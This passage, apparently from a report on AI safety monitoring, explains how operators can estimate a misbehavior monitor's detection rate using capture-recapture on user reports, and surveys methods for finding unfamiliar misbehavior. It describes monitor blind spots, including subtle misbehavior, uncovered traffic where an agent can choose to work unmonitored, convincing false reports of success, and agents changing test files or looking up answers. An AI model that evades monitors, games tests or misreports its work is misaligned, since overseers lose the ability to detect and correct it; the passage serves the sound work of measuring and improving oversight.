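Users and employees sometimes report misbehavior without knowing whether the monitor flagged it. The operator can use these reports to estimate the detection rate through capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count wild animals. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about half of the population.

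For a monitor, the true alarms are the first batch and the confirmed user reports are the second. Suppose reviewers confirm 90 of the example's alarms in a day, and users report 20 bad sessions, 18 of which the monitor also flagged. Without anyone searching the unflagged sessions, we can estimate the detection rate as 18 out of 20, or 90%, and the number of bad sessions as 90 × 20 / 18 = 100. But with only 20 reports, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 68% to 99%.

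The method assumes that the monitor is no more likely to flag bad sessions that users report than bad sessions they don't report. This is often false, because users and the monitor both tend to catch flagrant misbehavior. The table gives an example with 1,000 bad sessions.

| | Bad sessions | Monitor flags | Users report | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagrant | 500 | 490 | 150 | 147 |
| Subtle | 500 | 200 | 10 | 4 |
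| Total | 1,000 | 690 | 160 | 151 |

The monitor flagged 151 of the 160 reported sessions, so its estimated detection rate is 94%, but the true rate is 69%. That puts the estimated total at 731 bad sessions instead of 1,000. More reports of the same kind would narrow the interval around the wrong answer. Separate estimates for flagrant and subtle misbehavior would be correct, but the one for subtle misbehavior would depend on only ten reports.

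Alarms can also cause reports. If the monitor pauses a session and alerts the user, who then reports the problem, the operator should exclude the report because it isn't independent of the alarm. Counting such reports makes the estimated detection rate too high. The estimate will be too low if users mostly report problems that don't appear in the monitor's input, such as an agent's effect on a system whose logs the monitor doesn't receive.

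OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as SecurityBrief New Zealand also describes. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were 20 reports and they were typical of all misbehavior, the detection rate would probably be at least 86%. With 200, it would probably be at least 98.5%. But employees can report only what they notice, so the detection rate for subtle misbehavior could be much lower.

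The monitor also left slightly less than 0.1% of traffic uncovered. In the example, 0.1% of traffic is 100 sessions a day, the same as the daily number of bad sessions. An operator should include uncovered sessions in audits, particularly if an agent or user can choose to work where the monitor doesn't run.

### Looking for unfamiliar misbehavior

Users may also react to misbehavior without reporting it. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, then judge whether ChatGPT was responsible. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT wrote spreadsheet code that deleted entire rows, when the user might have meant only some of the cells. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code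 and complained that all the data was gone.

If the example's misses were also twice as common in such sessions, auditors would still have to read about 5,000 of these sessions to find one miss. The search would also overlook misbehavior that pleases the user, such as a convincing false report of success. Sheahan tested the judges on a set with more misbehavior than ordinary traffic, so their F1 scores don't show their precision in deployment.

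OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with language models to find conversations worth evaluating. An operator using such a method can estimate the number of misses only by recording each conversation's chance of selection. Otherwise, finding 20 bad conversations could mean either that misses are common or that the search is good at finding them.

*Hodoscope* (2026) looks for misbehavior without defining it first. It summarizes agents' actions, converts the summaries into numbers that place similar actions near each other, and chooses the order in which a person inspects the actions. The tests measured how many actions a person would read before reaching the first confirmed misbehavior, such as an agent changing a test file or looking up the correct answer in a project's history. Strict rules identified the confirmed cases, so misbehavior that the rules didn't recognize could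 have appeared earlier.

A search like this can find a type of misbehavior that nobody has staged or reported, but auditors can't extrapolate from the number of cases it finds to all traffic because they don't review sessions in random order. Once auditors confirm a new type, the operator can define it, search past sessions for more examples, and measure how many the monitor flagged.
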